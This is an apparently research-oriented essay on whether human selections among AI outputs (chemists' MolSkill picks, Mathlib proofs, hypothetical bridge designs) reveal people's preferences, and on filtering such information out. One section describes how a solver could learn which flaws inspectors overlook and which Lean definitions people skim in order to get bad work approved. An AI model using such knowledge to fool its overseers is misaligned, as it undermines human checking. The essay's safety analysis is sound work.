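In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (2023), Choung, Vianello and colleagues showed 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis pairs of molecules and asked which one in each pair they would follow up early in the search for a drug. The researchers kept the question vague so that the chemists would rely on intuition. Over several months, the researchers collected more than 5,000 picks and used them to train a reward model called MolSkill.

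The researchers first ran two trial rounds, with nine chemists and then fourteen. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the chemists' agreement with one another was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. Their agreement with their own earlier picks was about 0.6. Some complained that both molecules in a pair had obvious problems, so the researchers removed such molecules from later rounds.

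MolSkill's prediction score rose from about 0.6 with 1,000 pairs to just over 0.74 with 5,000 (again, 0.5 means guessing), and it was still rising when the data ran out. The chemists often disagreed, but they evidently shared some tastes that a model could learn.

Choung and colleagues also compared MolSkill's scores with standard chemical measures, such as a formula for how much a molecule resembles existing drugs. No correlation exceeded 0.4, so no single measure accounted for more than about 16% of the variation in the scores. The chemists' picks therefore seem to contain information that the usual measures miss. But MolSkill calculates its scores from a molecule's structure and a list of standard measures, so part of what it learned may be how chemists weigh familiar properties against one another.

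The molecules in MolSkill all came from ChEMBL, not from an AI system. MolSkill therefore shows that experts' picks can reveal preferences that standard measures miss, but not that picks among machine proposals reveal more than picks among human work. *Towards Interpretable Models of Chemist Preferences for Human-in-the-Loop Assisted Drug Discovery*, by Nahal, Heinonen and Kabeshov, is closer to a case of people adopting AI outputs. Its method uses chemists' likes and dislikes of molecules that mostly come from generative models, and tries to infer the reasoning behind those judgments.

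Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, tested whether leading language models of the time could already predict the Novartis chemists' choices. They asked the models the same question the chemists had answered, using 1,000 of the MolSkill pairs. The models often did no better than guessing, although the best of them outscored every human expert in the study on a broad set of chemistry questions.

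This is some of the best evidence that experts' picks can add information even for a solver trained on the web. It isn't conclusive, because the models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better. The training text may also have contained the chemists' preferences, but in a form the models couldn't apply to a particular pair of molecules.

A solver that saw only the molecules chemists adopted would learn less than MolSkill did, because its data wouldn't show which chemist chose which molecule. *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* modelled individual chemists' choices and found that seven of them relied largely on how a molecule's rings were arranged, but didn't all like the same arrangements. If chemists with opposite tastes publish equally often, their preferences could cancel out in that data.

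Published data can also reflect chemists' preferences when no chemist has compared the molecules in it. Novartis uses MolSkill to filter large numbers of candidate molecules, including designs from AI systems, so the molecules that pass reflect the 35 chemists' earlier choices.

### Which proofs do people keep?

Formal mathematics looks like a better source of data for a solver meant to know little about people. Mathematicians write formal proofs in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks them. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes this check as exhaustive, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Whether Lean accepts a proof depends only on the statement and the proof, so the result adds no information about people for a solver that already has both.

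But people decide which problems to pose and how to state them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but accidentally allows the numbers to be zero. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, although it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Correcting it requires knowing what mathematicians meant.

The choice of problems also carries information about people. *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) lists a project that collects formal statements of open problems and another that aims to state the theorems published in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. A solver trained on those theorems would learn something about what the journal's editors and referees considered important, even if AI systems wrote every proof.

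People also decide which correct proofs are worth keeping. Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) note in *CSLib* that Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, has played a critical role in training AI systems to reason about mathematics. According to Lean Community's *How to contribute to mathlib*, contributors may use AI, but they must disclose which tools they used and how, understand the code, and be able to vouch for it. According to the same guide, AI-written code falls far short of Mathlib's standards as of March 2026. The library's volunteer maintainers have the final say on every contribution.

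Contributions to Mathlib must be more than correct. Lean Community's *Mathlib's values* asks for code that is easy to maintain, definitions that apply as widely as possible, and theorems that assume little and conclude a lot. The contribution guide adds that a new topic should be something mathematics departments teach or study, and that it may not fit if it falls outside the maintainers' interests. Mathlib's contents therefore reflect what a particular group of people cares about.

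Mathematicians sometimes throw away AI-written proofs that Lean has accepted. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that was formalising a result about packing spheres in eight dimensions when a company produced its own version with AI. The team found it easier to start again, still with plenty of help from AI, than to clean up the company's code. After Anthropic's Claude verified Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code, Buzzard praised the result but carried on formalising a more modern proof. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues think Claude's code probably has little lasting value.

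If people kept one of a hundred correct proofs, their choice could carry up to 6.6 bits of information. Much of that information might be about mathematics rather than people, since a more general theorem is useful to an AI system too.

In Tau Ceti, a newer Lean library, people write the plans and the review standards, while AI systems write and review the code. The project won't submit its material to Mathlib, but Mathlib's contributors are welcome to adopt and improve it. Both libraries are public, so a later solver could compare them to see which options the contributors took and which they passed over, which it couldn't learn from the published bridges. However, contributors may have left many proofs because they never looked at them.

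The solver might not need the comparison, because Tau Ceti publishes its review standards, which cover matters such as generality, naming and reuse. A few pages of such standards could reveal more about how mathematicians judge code than thousands of adopted proofs would.

### Does the solver know the field, or the inspectors?

Learning which theorems are useful is different from learning what will get a bad theorem past a reviewer. A bridge-designing system needs to know that people dislike a deck that sways, but not that inspectors rarely read the appendix on foundations. Both facts are about people, but only knowing the second makes inspectors' approval weaker evidence that a design is good.

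We can separate the two using mutual information. Let J be the inspectors' verdicts on new designs and Q the designs' actual quality, including how well they serve people's goals. The harmful part of what adopted outputs add is

I(J; A | Q, D)

or what they reveal about the verdicts beyond what quality and the other training data explain. If inspectors always approved good designs and rejected bad ones, this would be zero, however much the solver had learned about what people want.

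Real inspectors make mistakes, and adopted outputs can reveal which ones. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 flawed bridges, 50 with weak handrails and 50 with weak foundations. Engineers notice and reject 45 of those with weak handrails, but only five of those with weak foundations. The published record then contains five bridges with weak handrails and 45 with weak foundations. Without reading any psychology, a solver could infer that engineers often overlook weak foundations, provided it knew enough engineering to find the flaws and knew that the system had proposed both kinds equally often.

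Bridges that engineers designed themselves would also contain flaws they had missed. But a solver would find these flaws harder to interpret. If weak foundations were common, the reason could be either that engineers overlook them or that they are an easy mistake to make.

The MolSkill experiments include a small example of poor outputs getting high scores. Choung and colleagues had an AI system generate molecules that MolSkill would rate highly. Some of the molecules became strange or chemically invalid when their scores went beyond the range seen in training, so the researchers found it useful to stop or limit the search as scores approached the edge of that range. The system was exploiting errors in MolSkill rather than errors in the chemists' judgment, since the chemists might well have rejected those molecules.

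A proof checker such as Lean protects against some of this. Even exact information about what mathematicians like wouldn't help a solver get an invalid step past Lean, although the solver might exploit a bug in Lean. The weak point is the human check that the formal statement means what people think it means. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a famously long proof, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. A solver that could predict which definitions people skim could mislead them there.

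*Thoughts on Human Models* points out that people also don't want to be fooled. A system that had learned this preference and acted on it might avoid misleading its inspectors. But the inspectors would then be relying on the system having learned the right preference, which is part of what they were supposed to check.

### Can developers hide what people chose?

One way to hide people's choices is to publish every proposal without marking which one a person picked. The collection then shows what the AI system proposed but not what anyone preferred. The prompt can still reveal what the person asked for.

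Publishing the rejected options along with the chosen one can reveal more than publishing the chosen one alone, provided readers can tell which was chosen. In the earlier example where durable proposals were rare, seeing both proposals and the pick gave an observer roughly twice as much information about the engineer's goal as seeing only the pick, because the observer could tell whether the engineer had rejected a durable bridge or had never been offered one.

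Removing every mark of people's choices is difficult. Even if eight designs appear in random order without labels, the engineer will build only one, and photographs and inspection reports will show which. Later papers that use a proof mark it in much the same way.

Publishing everything also makes more work for readers. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, describe the mathematical community as a filter that depends on limited human attention. They object to OpenAI's release of 722 AI-written manuscripts partly because readers can't sort through so many. If readers picked out the useful ones by citing them, the citations would be a new public record of their choices.

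**Choosing at random.** A developer could instead publish a proposal picked at random from those that pass a formal test. The random pick would add no information about people, but the test might, because somebody decided what it should measure, just as somebody decided which computer-generated bridges were too tall for BridgeNet. If the proposals contain no new information about people, a million bridges chosen this way can't reveal more about people's goals than the test does, whereas a million personal picks could keep adding information.

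A short test is also easier to inspect than a million choices. In a related proposal, Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that safety researchers replace human feedback with an independent algorithm where the method allows it.

However, a random design may be much worse than one an expert would have picked. An engineer who dislikes the result may also rerun the selection until a better one appears, which makes the design a personal choice again. In mathematics, experts seem to want more human selection. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends curated collections of mathematics and formal libraries built with guidance from subject experts.

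Labelling AI outputs would help a developer find and remove the ones people adopted, but labels wouldn't hide anything by themselves. If the outputs stayed in the training data, labels could make people's choices easier to infer, because a solver would no longer mistake the outputs people picked for unaided human work. Labels also get lost. For example, Mathlib asks contributors to disclose AI use in the pull request description, so a dataset made only from the library's code would leave the disclosure out.

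Recent experiments show that filtering the training data can keep a subject out of a model quite effectively. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained without text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The models knew little about the subject, and their general abilities were unaffected. They also resisted further training meant to restore the knowledge, up to 300 million tokens of it.

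More precise filtering can work better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares removing whole documents about medicine with removing individual tokens. It measures how much computing power an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered model does. For the largest models tested, removing documents cut this figure by a factor of about 30, while removing tokens cut it by a factor of more than 7,000. Both methods worked better as the models grew. Removing tokens also slightly weakened the models in the neighbouring subject of biology.

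In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by training a model against medical text while it learned from filtered data. For a model with a billion parameters, recovering the medical knowledge then took over 20 times as much training text as after filtering alone.

All three sets of experiments concern biology or medicine, which a filter can often recognise from a passage or even a single word. People's preferences among bridges are harder to filter out because they show partly in how often each design appears. A filter could delete every sentence that mentions an engineer's wishes and still leave 65 twisting decks for every 35 beams.

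A developer who knew that the AI system had originally proposed equal numbers could restore the balance by keeping all the beams and a random 54% of the twisting decks. But this would hide only the preference the developer had thought of. The remaining bridges could still show that people favoured steel, low handrails or confident safety reports.

Removing all adopted outputs would avoid this problem, if the developer could identify them. Their removal would probably make little difference to how much a solver trained on the web knew about people, because so much human writing would remain. It could matter more for a solver trained on molecules, but the chemists' own molecules would still carry traces of their goals. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI system trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and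 video. For bridges, the developer might generate the designs by computer and test them in simulation, so that people's goals entered only through the generator, the tests and the choice of problems.
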